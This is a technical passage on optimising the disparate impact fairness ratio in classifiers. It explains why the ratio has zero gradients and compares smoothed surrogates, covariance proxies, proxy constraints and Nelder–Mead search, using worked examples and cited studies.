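For the ten people in the threshold table, DI is 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5. The nearest scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so every threshold between them gives the same decisions. The slope at a threshold t can be estimated as (DI(t + h) − DI(t − h)) / (2h) for a small h. At t = 0.5, this is exactly zero for any h below 0.05. At t = 0.45, DI drops from 0.75 just below the threshold to 0.5 just above it, so the estimate is −12.5 for h = 0.01 and −125 for h = 0.001, and its magnitude grows without limit as h shrinks.

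Gradient descent that starts at a threshold of 0.5 therefore stays there, whatever the step size, even though a threshold of 0.40 has a DI of 0.75. It would also stay at 0.57 if it started there, where DI is only 0.25. Software that stops when the gradient is close to zero would immediately report success in both cases.

At a threshold of 0.5, the two groups' selection rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The slope of the disparate impact ratio (DI) is 1/0.8 = 1.25 with respect to the lower rate and −0.4/0.8² = −0.625 with respect to the higher one. The chain rule multiplies these slopes by the slopes of the rates with respect to the threshold, which are both zero, so the gradient of DI with respect to the threshold is also zero.

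DI is still piecewise constant when the model has more parameters. Logistic regression with two features and a constant has three weights. For each person, the space of possible weights is divided into a part where the classifier accepts them and a part where it rejects them. With ten people, these divisions create at most 92 regions, and DI is constant inside each one. With a thousand people, there can be up to 999,002 regions. The regions get smaller as the data set grows, but the gradient inside them remains zero.

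The leak detector that Strotherm and Hammer use has one indicator nested inside another. Each pressure sensor j has a residual, the gap between the pressure it measures and a prediction based on the other sensors. The detector raises the alarm if at least one residual exceeds its sensor's threshold θ_j:

decision = I( Σ I(residual_j > θ_j) ≥ 1 ).

Moving θ_j past a residual changes the decision only if no other sensor is over its threshold at that moment, so even some crossings have no effect.

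### The accuracy floor is a step function too

Accuracy is also an average of indicators, one for each person, equal to 1 when the decision matches the label. In the ten-person example with λ = 0.12, a threshold of 0.82 gives an accuracy of 0.7, which is below the floor. The slope of accuracy there is zero, so it doesn't show a gradient method which way to move the threshold to meet the floor. Adding a penalty for the shortfall to the objective doesn't help, because the penalty is constant wherever accuracy is constant.

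Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) met the same obstacle in *Balancing Act* when removing weights from a neural network to make it smaller. They limit how much more accuracy any group may lose than the data set as a whole. Since accuracy provides no gradient, they compute gradients from the loss instead.

The accuracy-constrained problem of Zafar and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it limits the loss. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, also use the loss in their constraints, limiting how much it differs between groups, because it is continuous. They describe rate constraints as piecewise constant and therefore unsuitable for first-order methods, which rely on gradients. Strotherm and Hammer limit accuracy instead of the loss, which makes the limit easier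 to interpret but provides no useful gradient.

### Kinks, jumps, flat stretches and non-convexity

Gradient descent works on many functions that are non-differentiable, non-convex or both. DI is both, but neither property explains why gradient descent fails completely on it. Papers on fair training often attribute the failure to non-differentiability. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) says that non-differentiability rules out any gradient-based algorithm for such constraints, and *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) names non-convexity alongside it.

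A function is non-differentiable where it has no single slope, discontinuous where its value jumps, and flat over any stretch where its slope is zero. It is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so any local minimum is also the global one. The table shows the results of using gradient descent to minimise five simple functions, starting from x = 2.5 with suitably small steps.

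| Function | Kinks or jumps | Flat at the start | Convex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∣x∣ | Kink at 0 | No | Yes | Gets close to the minimum at 0 |
| ∣x∣, plus 1 where x > 2 | Kink at 0, jump at 2 | No | No | Gets close to the minimum at 0 |
| x⁴ − 2x² + x/2 | None | No | No | Stops near 0.93, though the lowest point is near −1.06 |
| The smaller of ∣x∣ and 1 | Kinks at 0, 1 and −1 | Yes | No | Stays at 2.5 |
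| ∣x∣ rounded up to a whole number | Jumps at whole numbers | Yes | No | Stays at 2.5 |

The function |x| has no slope at 0, but everywhere else its slope is 1 or −1 and points away from the minimum. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent goes from 2.5 to 0.1 in six steps and then alternates between −0.3 and 0.1. Shrinking the steps over time brings it arbitrarily close to 0. The jump in the second function doesn't stop gradient descent either, because the slopes on both sides lead toward the minimum. The fourth function has no jumps, but gradient descent can't move because it starts on a flat part. The staircase in the last row is the most similar to DI.

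Many neural networks use the function ReLU, which returns 0 for negative x and x otherwise. *A Simple Differentiable Programming Language* (2019) notes that ReLU is not differentiable at 0, and that returning 1 instead of x for non-negative inputs makes it discontinuous as well. ReLU still has a useful slope for positive x, and networks with huge numbers of ReLUs train well. The altered function is a hard decision, with a slope of zero on both sides of 0. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that the derivatives of such functions exist almost everywhere but are uninformative.

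The problem is also non-convex, so a search could end on the wrong peak even if it had useful slopes to follow. In the ten-person example, thresholds of 0.32 and 0.82 both have a DI of 1, while 0.57, halfway between them, has a DI of 0.25. Non-convexity also affects how constraints are handled. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers adds a weighted penalty for violating each constraint and adjusts the weights during training. Cotter and colleagues point out that, on a non-convex problem, this process may swing between different solutions and never settle.

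### Why Zafar and colleagues avoided the p%-rule

Zafar and colleagues give two reasons for not building the p%-rule, and with it the ratio, directly into training. One is that the ratio is a non-convex function of the parameters, which makes the training problem hard to solve efficiently. This mattered a lot to them because with a non-convex constraint they would have lost the guarantee of finding the global optimum. The objection is weaker for neural networks, since their training is non-convex anyway.

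Their other, more serious reason is the flatness described above. The ratio doesn't change when the decision boundary moves, as long as everyone stays on the same side of it. They say the ratio has saddle points, and they cite 2014 work by Yann Dauphin and colleagues on the difficulties these cause, but the term understates the problem. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the function rises in some directions and falls in others, so a method that measures curvature can find a way down. Inside one of the flat regions of DI the curvature is also zero, so second derivatives don't help either.

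### Kinks from the lowest and highest rates

Taking the minimum and maximum over groups would put kinks in DI even if every positive rate were a smooth function of the parameters. Suppose one group's rate stays at 0.5 while the other's rises from 0.4. DI rises with a slope of 2 until the rates are equal, and just beyond that point its slope is −2. This kink is exactly at DI = 1, the value the search is meant to reach. A method with a fixed step size would keep stepping over it, as it would when minimising |x|.

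With three groups, the gradient has no term for the middle group until training raises the lowest group's selection rate above the middle group's. The middle group then becomes the lowest, and the gradient abruptly switches to it. This can make training uneven, but the ratio still has a useful slope on either side of each switch.

### The same ratio in an infinite population

The claim that decisions change only at separate crossings depends on having a finite number of people. In an infinite population where the scores of group k are spread continuously with density f_k, the positive rate at threshold t is the area under f_k to the right of t, so its slope is −f_k(t). Raising the threshold slightly therefore rejects a small additional share of people, except where nobody has a score.

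Write L for the group with the lowest rate and H for the group with the highest. As long as these remain the same two groups, the quotient rule gives

dDI/dt = (r_L × f_H − r_H × f_L) / r_H² = DI × (f_H/r_H − f_L/r_L),

with all rates and densities taken at t. The term f/r is the density of people right at the threshold divided by the share of the group that the classifier accepts. It measures how quickly the group loses its accepted members as the threshold rises. DI falls if the group with the lower rate loses them faster in proportion.

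For example, let scores run from 0 to 1 with densities 2s in one group and 2(1 − s) in the other. At a threshold of t, the positive rates are 1 − t² and (1 − t)², so DI = (1 − t)/(1 + t). At t = 0.5, DI is 0.333 and its slope is −0.889. Lowering the threshold to 0.49 raises DI to 0.342, an increase of about 0.009, which matches the slope. Gradient descent on −DI would continue to t = 0, where the classifier accepts everyone, unless the accuracy floor stopped it.

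Accuracy also has a slope here with respect to the threshold t. If π is the share of people with label 1, and g₁ and g₀ are the densities of scores among people with labels 1 and 0, the slope is (1 − π) × g₀(t) − π × g₁(t), because raising the threshold corrects some mistakes about people with label 0 and creates some about people with label 1.

Even a very large sample isn't enough to recover these slopes. With a million people, the measured DI would be very close to its population value at every threshold, but its exact gradient would still be zero almost everywhere. *Generalizing the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Method Through a Push-Out Leibniz Integration Approach* (2025) gives a small example of the same effect. Let X be a random number from an exponential distribution with rate θ, and consider the indicator I(X < θ). For any fixed X, its slope in θ is zero except at θ = X, so averaging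 these slopes over X gives zero. But the average of the indicator is the probability that X is below θ, which is 1 − e^(−θ²) and has a slope of about 0.74 at θ = 1.

One can still estimate the population slope from a sample. *Stochastic Algorithmic Differentiation of (Expectations of) Discontinuous Functions (Indicator Functions)* (2018) does this for simulations by estimating the density at the point where the indicator switches. For a classifier, one could count the people whose scores fall in a small window around the threshold. If 30 of a group's 1,000 members have scores within 0.01 of it, the estimated density is 30/(1,000 × 0.02) = 1.5, with a sampling error of roughly 18%. A window one-tenth as wide would contain about three people and give an error of nearly 60%. As the width approaches zero, the count and the estimated slope almost always fall to zero. A usable estimate therefore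 needs a window wide enough to include some people, which blurs the threshold.

The ratio's gradient vanishes only when the ratio is computed from hard decisions on a finite sample. If a classifier instead accepted each person at random, with a probability equal to their score, a group's expected positive rate would be its average score, which changes smoothly with the weights even when there are only ten people. In the example, the averages are 0.66 and 0.48, and their ratio is 0.73. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, also attribute the difficulty to hard decisions. They write that the indicator breaks both convexity and differentiability, and they constrain average outputs instead.

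### When gradient-free search is necessary

Optimising the exact ratio on a finite data set requires a method that does not use its gradient. Checking every possibility, as for the ten people, soon becomes impossible with several thresholds. Three thresholds and 1,000 cases give about a billion combinations, and with the 33 thresholds of the larger water network, the number of combinations has 100 digits. That leaves gradient-free search, such as the Nelder–Mead method, which compares the values of DI at a few trial points. This kind of search can also fail if all its trial points fall inside the same flat region.

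Gradient methods can still optimise a smoothed version of the ratio. Strotherm and Hammer could have built one, because for their other methods they replaced the indicators in the same leak detector with smooth curves and trained it with BFGS, a gradient-based algorithm. Dividing the smoothed detector's lowest average output by its highest would have given a ratio with usable gradients. They present the non-differentiable formulation as a choice, writing that they "like to test" their problem in that form.

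The extended study, *Fairness-enhancing classification methods for non-binary sensitive features*, uses both the smoothed and the original detector in the methods that constrain covariance, but only the original to optimise the ratio. Neither paper therefore tests whether the exact ratio gives better results than a smoothed version of it.

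## Smoothed and substitute measures that allow gradients

The main objection to searching without gradients is that a small change to the measure makes them usable. If each decision changes gradually instead of jumping as the score passes the threshold, the positive rates and their ratio have useful gradients. Standard training software can then adjust thousands or millions of parameters at once. However, training now improves a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the actual ratio, and a good surrogate value doesn't guarantee a good ratio.

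### Replacing the jump with a sigmoid

Write v for a person's score minus the threshold. The exact rule accepts the person when v is above 0, so the decision jumps from 0 to 1 there. The sigmoid function

σ_b(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−bv))

climbs from 0 to 1 without a jump, and the number b sets how steeply. Its slope is b × σ_b(v) × (1 − σ_b(v)). Averaging the sigmoids over a group gives a smoothed positive rate, and dividing the lowest smoothed rate by the highest gives a smoothed ratio.

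A large b makes the sigmoid approximate the jump closely but leaves it nearly flat outside a narrow band around the threshold. At b = 100, the slope is 25 at the threshold, 0.66 at a distance of 0.05 and about 0.005 at a distance of 0.1. At b = 10, it is 2.5 at the threshold and still about 2 at a distance of 0.1. But someone who scores 0.1 above the threshold then counts as 0.73 of an acceptance, and someone who scores 0.1 below it counts as 0.27. Choosing b therefore means balancing the closeness of the approximation against the quality of the gradient, as Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) point out in *FAIRRET*.

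The smoothed ratio for the ten people at a threshold of 0.5 depends heavily on b. The last column gives the ratio's slope with respect to the threshold.

| b | Smoothed rate, A | Smoothed rate, B | Smoothed ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.60 | −1.12 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Exact rule | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0 |

All three sigmoids give the right direction, since lowering the threshold to 0.40 raises the exact DI to 0.75. But at b = 1, the smoothed ratio easily passes the four-fifths rule while the exact ratio fails it. Scores between 0 and 1 are at most 0.5 from a threshold of 0.5, so σ₁ stays between 0.38 and 0.62 for everyone. The smoothed ratio therefore can't fall below 0.61, however unequal the decisions are.

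A gentle sigmoid can also help by smoothing out dips in the DI. With λ = 0.12, a dip in the exact DI kept a local search that started at a threshold of 0.65 from reaching the better solution at 0.40. At b = 10 the dip disappears, and the smoothed ratio rises steadily from 0.48 at a threshold of 0.65 to 0.72 at 0.40, with exact accuracy above the floor throughout. At b = 100 the slope at 0.65 has the opposite sign, so gradient ascent raises the threshold towards the inferior solution. It therefore makes sense to start with a small b and raise it during training.

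If decisions were random, with the sigmoid's value as the probability of acceptance, the smoothed rates would be correct on average. But Buyl and colleagues warn that random decisions add possibly unwanted noise, and that people may apply a hard threshold in practice anyway.

### Errors in the smoothed leak detector

Strotherm and Hammer need two layers of sigmoids, because their detector has one indicator nested inside another. The smoothed output is

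σ_b( Σ σ_b(residual_j − θ_j) − T ),

with b = 100 and an alarm level T of 0.8. Since the exact rule requires at least one sensor above its threshold, the obvious choice for T would be 1. But a sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so a single sensor, however far above its threshold, could then never push the output above 0.5. Lowering T fixes this and creates errors of its own.

Suppose one sensor is 0.01 above its threshold and the others are far below theirs. The exact rule raises the alarm. In the smoothed version, the inner sigmoid is 0.73, which is 0.07 below T, and the output is about 0.001. If three sensors are instead each 0.005 below their thresholds, the exact rule raises no alarm, but each inner sigmoid is 0.38, the sum is 1.13, and the output is almost 1.

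If an output above 0.5 counts as an alarm, a single sensor has to exceed its threshold by about 0.014 to trigger one. Three sensors can trigger an alarm together while each is up to 0.010 below its threshold, and 33 sensors could do so while each is up to 0.037 below. How much this matters depends on how many residuals lie within a few hundredths of a threshold. Training also adjusts the thresholds to suit the smoothed rule, so using them in the exact rule gives a somewhat different detector.

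Nesting also makes the gradient vanish faster, because the chain rule multiplies the slopes of the two sigmoids. For a lone sensor 0.1 below its threshold, the slope of the output is about 10⁻³⁵, compared with 0.005 for a single sigmoid. Such a moment contributes effectively nothing to training, which depends on moments when some sensor is close to its threshold.

### What the covariance proxy measures

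Zafar and colleagues leave out the threshold altogether and use the signed distance d from the decision boundary. Let a be 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of group 0, let p be the share of people in group 1, and let D₁ and D₀ be the average distances in the two groups. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The average of a × d is p × D₁, since members of group 0 add nothing to it, so

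Cov = p × D₁ − p × (p × D₁ + (1 − p) × D₀) = p × (1 − p) × (D₁ − D₀).

The covariance is the difference between the groups' average distances, multiplied by a number that depends only on the group sizes. In a linear classifier, the distance d is a weighted sum of the features, so the covariance is linear in the weights and its absolute value is convex.

If hard decisions replaced the distances, D₁ and D₀ would be the positive rates, and zero covariance would mean a DI of exactly 1, provided the classifier accepted anyone. With distances, zero covariance means only that the averages are equal. Suppose four of the five people in one group have a distance of 0.1 and the fifth has −0.4, while four of the five in the other group have −0.1 and the fifth has 0.4. Both averages are 0, so the covariance is 0. The classifier accepts 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so DI is 0.25.

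The covariance proxy also changes with the scale of the weights. Dividing every weight of a linear classifier by ten divides the covariance by ten but changes none of the classifier's decisions. Zafar and colleagues' limit on the loss discourages this, because scores closer to zero usually mean a higher loss. An accuracy floor would not discourage it, so if training minimised this covariance instead of −DI under such a floor, it could bring the covariance arbitrarily close to zero without changing any decisions.

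Even a covariance with hard decisions measures the difference in positive rates, not their ratio, so it can be small when the rates are low and the ratio is poor. It also depends on group sizes. A covariance of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of 0.04 for two groups of equal size, but to about 0.22 in the bank marketing data, where fewer than 5% of clients are in the smaller age group.

Strotherm and Hammer use the detector's output instead of a distance, which avoids the problem of unequal scores with equal averages, apart from smoothing errors. But they compute each group's covariance over all times, including those without a leak. A time belongs to group k when a leak is active in part k of the network, so times without a leak belong to no group. If the covariance is zero for every group, each group's detection rate equals the overall alarm rate. The false alarm rate must then equal it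 too, so the detector is no better than chance.

A perfect detector, however, fails a strict covariance limit. If half of all times have a leak and the leaks are spread evenly over three groups, its covariance with each group is 1/6 × (1 − 0.5), or about 0.083. Any limit below that excludes it, even though its DI is 1. Computing the covariance only over times with a leak would solve this, since zero covariance would then require only equal detection rates.

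### Evidence from people far from the boundary

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020), Michael Lohaus, Michael Perrot and Ulrike von Luxburg showed that satisfying a surrogate constraint perfectly doesn't guarantee equal positive rates. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) take up this result and examine what causes the gap, which they define as the exact difference in positive rates minus the surrogate's version of it.

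Much of the trouble comes from people far from the decision boundary, because an unbounded surrogate gives them great weight. In the covariance, one person at a distance of 4 counts as much as forty people at 0.1, though each person receives only one decision. Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on three standard data sets and looked for such outliers in the test data. The outliers made up 7.6% of the people in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS (which concerns reoffending) and 0.8% in the bank marketing data, and the classifiers accepted almost all of them.

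The same team then used linear classifiers to compare surrogates on these data sets, and reported the difference in positive rates on test data. A sigmoid with adjustable steepness gave smaller differences than the three unbounded surrogates, one of which was equivalent to the covariance. Its results also varied less between runs, and accuracy was comparable. The team didn't measure the ratio in these experiments, but the explanation should also apply to it, because an outlier distorts an average score in the same way whether one subtracts the averages or divides them.

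They also tried to correct the gap during training by multiplying one group's surrogate by a factor chosen so that the smoothed difference matches the exact one, then retraining and recomputing the factor until it settles. For the ten people at b = 1, the factor for group B would be 0.28, because 0.54 − 0.28 × 0.49 is about 0.4, the exact difference. The correction made models trained with unbounded surrogates fairer but sometimes made those trained with sigmoids slightly less fair, so it seems most useful for surrogates that are probably a poor choice anyway.

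### Smooth constraints on the ratio

The most direct evidence on the ratio comes from Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. They minimise the loss and require each group's smoothed positive rate to be at least δ times the other's, so δ = 0.8 is a smoothed four-fifths rule. After training, they compute the ratio from the model's hard decisions and compare it with δ.

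They test the sigmoid and a second curve, the smoothed step. The smoothed step starts from a ramp that is 0 up to v = −0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at v = 0.5, and stays there. The ramp combines functions of the form max(v, 0), and replacing each of them with (v + √(v² + μ))/2, for a small positive μ, rounds off the corners. Both curves are non-convex, so training is no longer guaranteed to find a global optimum, but both stay between 0 and 1.

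Khatti and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on Adult, using 26,048 people and sex as the sensitive attribute, and a linear model on a data set of law students, using 16,638 people and race as the attribute. Without any scaling, the smoothed step produced ratios close to those requested, while the sigmoid's fell far short. If the threshold was 0.5, the narrow range of σ₁ explains the failure, since a smoothed ratio that can't fall below 0.61 always meets any lower requirement. When they multiplied v by 50 before applying either curve, the requested and achieved ratios matched closely on both data sets, and they report similar results on test data.

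The requirement began to affect training at a δ between 0.7 and 0.8 for the law students and between 0.3 and 0.4 for Adult, which suggests how unequal the classifiers were without it. At δ = 0.8, accuracy on Adult was 81.4%, compared with 84.6% for a model that had a different fairness constraint and failed the four-fifths rule. Limiting the covariance also raised the ratio, but Khatti and colleagues found it hard to predict which limit would produce a given ratio.

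A simple bound shows when the match should be close. Suppose that every person's smoothed decision is within γ of the hard one. Each group's smoothed rate is then within γ of its exact rate, and the smoothed difference is within 2γ of the exact difference. (Both teams print tighter bounds for the difference, which can't be right. If everyone in one group has a smoothed decision of 1 − γ and everyone in the other has γ, the smoothed difference is 1 − 2γ and the exact one is 1.) For the ratio, the same reasoning gives

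DI ≥ (lowest smoothed rate − γ) / (highest smoothed rate + γ).

With smoothed rates of 0.45 and 0.50 and γ = 0.01, DI is at least 0.86. With rates of 0.045 and 0.050, the smoothed ratio is still 0.9, but DI is only guaranteed to be at least 0.58. The ratio is therefore much more sensitive to smoothing errors when positive decisions are rare. A small γ tightens the bound but weakens the gradient, because it requires everyone's score to be well away from the threshold, where the sigmoid has little slope.

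Buyl and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss. They divide each group's smoothed acceptance rate by the overall rate and penalise the result's distance from 1. If every group's rate is within a fraction u of the overall rate, the smoothed ratio is at least (1 − u)/(1 + u), so u = 1/9 is enough for the four-fifths rule. Because of the division, a classifier cannot reduce the penalty just by accepting fewer people from every group, as it could if the penalty were on the difference between rates.

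### Differences of convex functions

Once a surrogate is non-convex, one still has to choose an algorithm for it. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters*, exploit the fact that common surrogates are differences of two convex functions. The ramp, for example, is max(v + ½, 0) − max(v − ½, 0). Their algorithm starts from parameters that meet the constraints and repeats three steps:

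1. Replace the convex function after each minus sign with its tangent at the current parameters.
2. Solve the resulting problem approximately. It is convex, because a convex function minus a straight line is convex.
3. Move to the solution and compute new tangents.

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so subtracting the tangent instead of the function never understates the unfairness. Parameters that satisfy the simplified constraint therefore also satisfy the original surrogate constraint. He and colleagues prove that the number of slope computations grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error requires about 16 times as many. The guarantee covers points that nearly satisfy the conditions for a local optimum, not necessarily a global one.

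They apply the method to differences in positive rates only within a chosen range of scores, such as people ranked between the top 5% and the top 30% of their group, because, they argue, disputes mostly concern applicants near the cut-off. They tested it on a version of the Adult data set, the bank marketing data and the law student data, with five random splits of each. In the test closest to ordinary positive rates, which used one fixed threshold, their method had the highest accuracy at every level of fairness on the law student data. On the other two data sets, it was the most accurate only at high levels of fairness and otherwise did about as well as the other methods.

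Two features of the tests weaken this evidence. Most of the rival methods constrained other fairness measures, so they were at a disadvantage when judged by this one. The classifiers also took group membership as an input, which would be disparate treatment under Zafar and colleagues' definition.

The approach fits the accuracy-constrained problem because, as He and colleagues note, minimising unfairness under a limit on prediction error keeps the same mathematical form. The ratio also fits, at least for a fixed requirement δ, because δ times one smoothed rate minus another is a weighted sum of ramps. To find the best ratio, one could raise δ step by step until the algorithm no longer finds a classifier above the accuracy floor.

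### Exact measures for the constraint weights

Gradients are necessary only for adjusting the model. The method of Lagrange multipliers also has to set a weight for each constraint, and for that it needs to know only how badly the model violates the constraint. Cotter and colleagues therefore proposed proxy constraints, in which a surrogate supplies the model's gradient and the exact measure updates the weights. Hashemizadeh and colleagues use this scheme for their pruned networks. In each round, the constraint weight becomes

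new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (exact measure − limit)),

and the model's parameters then take a gradient step on the loss plus the weighted surrogate.

In the ten-person example at a threshold of 0.5, the four-fifths rule requires 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 to be at most 0, but it is 0.24. The smoothed surrogate at b = 1 is 0.8 × 0.54 − 0.49, or about −0.06, which meets the requirement. If the constraint's weight depended on the surrogate, it would stay at zero and the constraint would have no effect on training. With the exact measure and a step size of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.12 per round until enough decisions change. A growing weight makes up for the surrogate's small slope, but it couldn't correct a slope in the wrong direction.

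In the accuracy-constrained problem, the ratio is the objective, so it has no constraint weight for this method to update. One can move the ratio into the constraints by maximising an extra number s, subject to the accuracy floor and to r_a ≥ s × r_b for every ordered pair of groups. The largest s that satisfies these conditions is DI. The method can then use the exact values of both the ratio and the accuracy to update the weights.

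Hashemizadeh and colleagues tested proxy constraints on how much more accuracy a group loses through pruning than the model loses overall, not on the ratio or on positive rates. They removed 92.5% of a face classifier's weights and limited this gap to 3 percentage points. On the training data, the worst group's gap was 2.3 points, compared with 8.6 for a method that constrained only the model's loss. On test data, it was 3.3 points for both methods. For an image classifier with a hundred groups and a limit of 2 points, the worst group's gap was 1.6 points on the training data but 13.8 on test data. Exact measures clearly helped the method meet the limits on the training data, but they did not prevent overfitting.

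Small groups cause a further problem because training usually estimates each group's rate from small random batches. If two groups both have a positive rate of 0.5 and a batch contains four people from each, the numbers of acceptances match in only 27% of batches, and the measured ratio is below 1 in the rest. Khatti and colleagues show that batches with fixed numbers of people from each group give a gradient of the smoothed difference that is correct on average, but dividing the rates removes this property. Hashemizadeh's team reduced the noise in their constraint weights by averaging stored recent results for each group.

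### Equal losses and unequal rates

The benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues shows that limiting the gap between the groups' losses can do little to equalize their positive rates. They trained small neural networks to predict which Oklahoma residents earn more than $50,000, using data on 17,917 people in two groups, white and non-white. They measured the inequality in positive rates as the average distance of the groups' rates from their mean.

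Plain training gave 0.095 on the training data, averaged over ten runs. The best constrained method met its limit on the losses but reduced this value only to 0.074, while the error rate rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. On test data, a simpler version of the same method had the lowest value, 0.058 against 0.098 for plain training, but its error rate was 24.4% against 20.9%. A third method, which alternates between reducing the loss and repairing violations, ended at 0.096 on the training data. Kliachkin and colleagues write both that it satisfied the limit best and that it favoured the loss over the limit, so it is unclear what its result means for the surrogate.

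All these figures concern differences in positive rates, and the benchmark doesn't report the ratio. The modest improvement is not surprising, because 30.8% of the white group and 20.7% of the non-white group have the positive label in these data, and a classifier can fit both groups equally well while reproducing that gap. Equal losses are a reasonable aim for someone who wants similar accuracy in each group, but a poor substitute for equal positive rates.

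### When a surrogate is good enough

A surrogate can be inaccurate in places as long as it leads training to a classifier with a good exact ratio. One can check the exact ratio at regular intervals by counting decisions, and keep the classifier with the highest exact DI among those whose exact accuracy is above the floor. This takes almost no extra computation, but it can't help if the gradients never lead to a good classifier.

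Surrogates work best when the model has many parameters, each group has thousands of training examples, and positive decisions are fairly common. A steep sigmoid or smoothed step then works well, as the results on the Adult and law student datasets show.

Smoothing can distort the ratio much more when positive decisions are rare. Suppose a classifier accepts 20 of 1,000 people in one group and 40 of 1,000 in another, so DI is 0.5. If training moves 30 rejected people in the first group to just below the threshold, where the sigmoid counts each as 0.4 of an acceptance, the smoothed ratio rises to 32/40 = 0.8, even though no decision has changed. If the acceptance rates were 0.4 and 0.5, the same error would raise the smoothed ratio only from 0.80 to 0.82.

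Gradients would help little in tuning the leak detector on the small network, because it has only three thresholds to set and the nested sigmoids add errors that the exact rule doesn't have. For a neural network with thousands of weights, a gradient-free search would need far too many trials, so a steep surrogate with exact checks makes more sense.

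## Optimising the exact ratio without gradients

A search that only compares function values can use the exact ratio and the exact accuracy. To set the leak detector's thresholds, Strotherm and Hammer chose the Nelder–Mead method, which dates from 1965 and also goes by the name downhill simplex. (The simplex algorithm for linear programming is a different method.)

### How Nelder–Mead works

Nelder–Mead searches for the lowest value of a function f, which here is −DI plus a term for the accuracy floor. With d parameters, it keeps d + 1 trial points, which form a simplex (a triangle for two parameters, a tetrahedron for three). For the leak detector, each point is a complete set of thresholds.

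The original description left some details open, such as what to do about ties. Lagarias, Reeds and colleagues (1998), in *Convergence Properties of the Nelder–Mead Simplex Method in Low Dimensions*, settled them. In their version, each round goes as follows, where c is the average of all the points except the worst:

1. **Order.** Sort the points from the lowest f (the best) to the highest (the worst).
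2. **Reflect.** Compute r = c + (c − worst point), which lies on the opposite side of c. If r is better than the second-worst point but not better than the best, it replaces the worst point and the round ends.
3. **Expand.** If r is better than the best point, try c + 2(r − c), which is twice as far from c. The better of the two replaces the worst point.
4. **Contract.** If r is no better than the second-worst point, try the point halfway between c and either r or the worst point, whichever of those two is better (the worst point if they tie). Keep the new point if it is at least as good as r in the first case, or strictly better than the worst point in the second.
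5. **Shrink.** If the contraction fails, move every point except the best halfway towards the best.

The search stops when the points are close together and their values nearly equal, or when it has used up its budget. Most rounds need one or two evaluations of f, but a round that ends in a shrink needs d + 2.

The standard coefficients are 1 for reflection, 2 for expansion, and ½ for contraction and shrinking. *Implementing the Nelder-Mead simplex algorithm with adaptive parameters* (Gao and Han, 2010) proposes making three of them depend on d. The last two columns give the values for the small water network (3 thresholds) and the larger one (33 thresholds).

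| Step | Standard | Adaptive | d = 3 | d = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expansion | 2 | 1 + 2/d | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Contraction | 0.5 | 0.75 − 1/(2d) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Shrinking | 0.5 | 1 − 1/d | 0.67 | 0.97 |

With 33 thresholds, an adaptive shrink step reduces the simplex's size by only 3%, while a standard one halves it. Gao and Han wanted to keep the simplex from becoming small or distorted too early.

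### Four searches on the ten people

The ten-person example has one threshold, so the simplex is two points and c is the better one. Let λ = 0.12, which puts the accuracy floor at 0.792, and let f = −DI + 100 × (the amount by which accuracy falls short of the floor). The highest DI that the floor allows is 0.75, at thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45. Whether the search reaches this range depends on the two starting points.

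| First point | Second point | Final threshold | Final DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 0.6825 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

In the second row, f is −0.5 at 0.50 and −0.25 at 0.59. Reflecting the worse point gives 0.41, where f is −0.75. This is the best value so far, so the method tries an expansion to 0.32. DI is 1 there, but accuracy is only 0.7, and the shortfall of 0.092 adds 9.2 to f. The method therefore keeps 0.41, and later rounds do not improve on it.

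In the fourth row, the second point has a DI of 0.5, better than the first point's 0.33. The search then reflects upwards to 0.83, where accuracy is below the floor, and eventually shrinks around 0.74. It never tests a threshold below 0.65.

### Plateaus and the size of the first simplex

The first and third searches fail because both starting points give the same decisions. When all values are equal, neither the reflected point nor the contracted point is better than the worst one, so the method shrinks the simplex. The next round starts in the same flat region and usually ends the same way. Once the points are close enough together to satisfy the stopping rule, the software reports success, even though the search has found no better point.

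Gao and Han's stopping rule requires all values to agree to within 10⁻⁴ and all points to lie within 10⁻⁴ of the best one in every coordinate. On a plateau the values agree from the start, so a simplex with an initial step of 0.05 stops after nine halvings, or 45 evaluations with 3 thresholds. With 33 thresholds and the adaptive coefficients, it needs 202 shrinks and about 7,000 evaluations. Most of these evaluations are wasted if the plateau is wide, but if it is narrow, the slower shrinking gives the search more chances to find a point outside it.

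The size of the first simplex therefore matters a lot. Gao and Han describe MATLAB's method as adding 0.05 to one coordinate of the starting point at a time, or 0.00025 if that coordinate is zero. The current code in MATLAB and in the Python library SciPy instead adds 5% of the coordinate's value, so a threshold of 0.50 gives a second point at 0.525, as in the first row of the table. For a leak threshold of 0.02, the step would be only 0.001.

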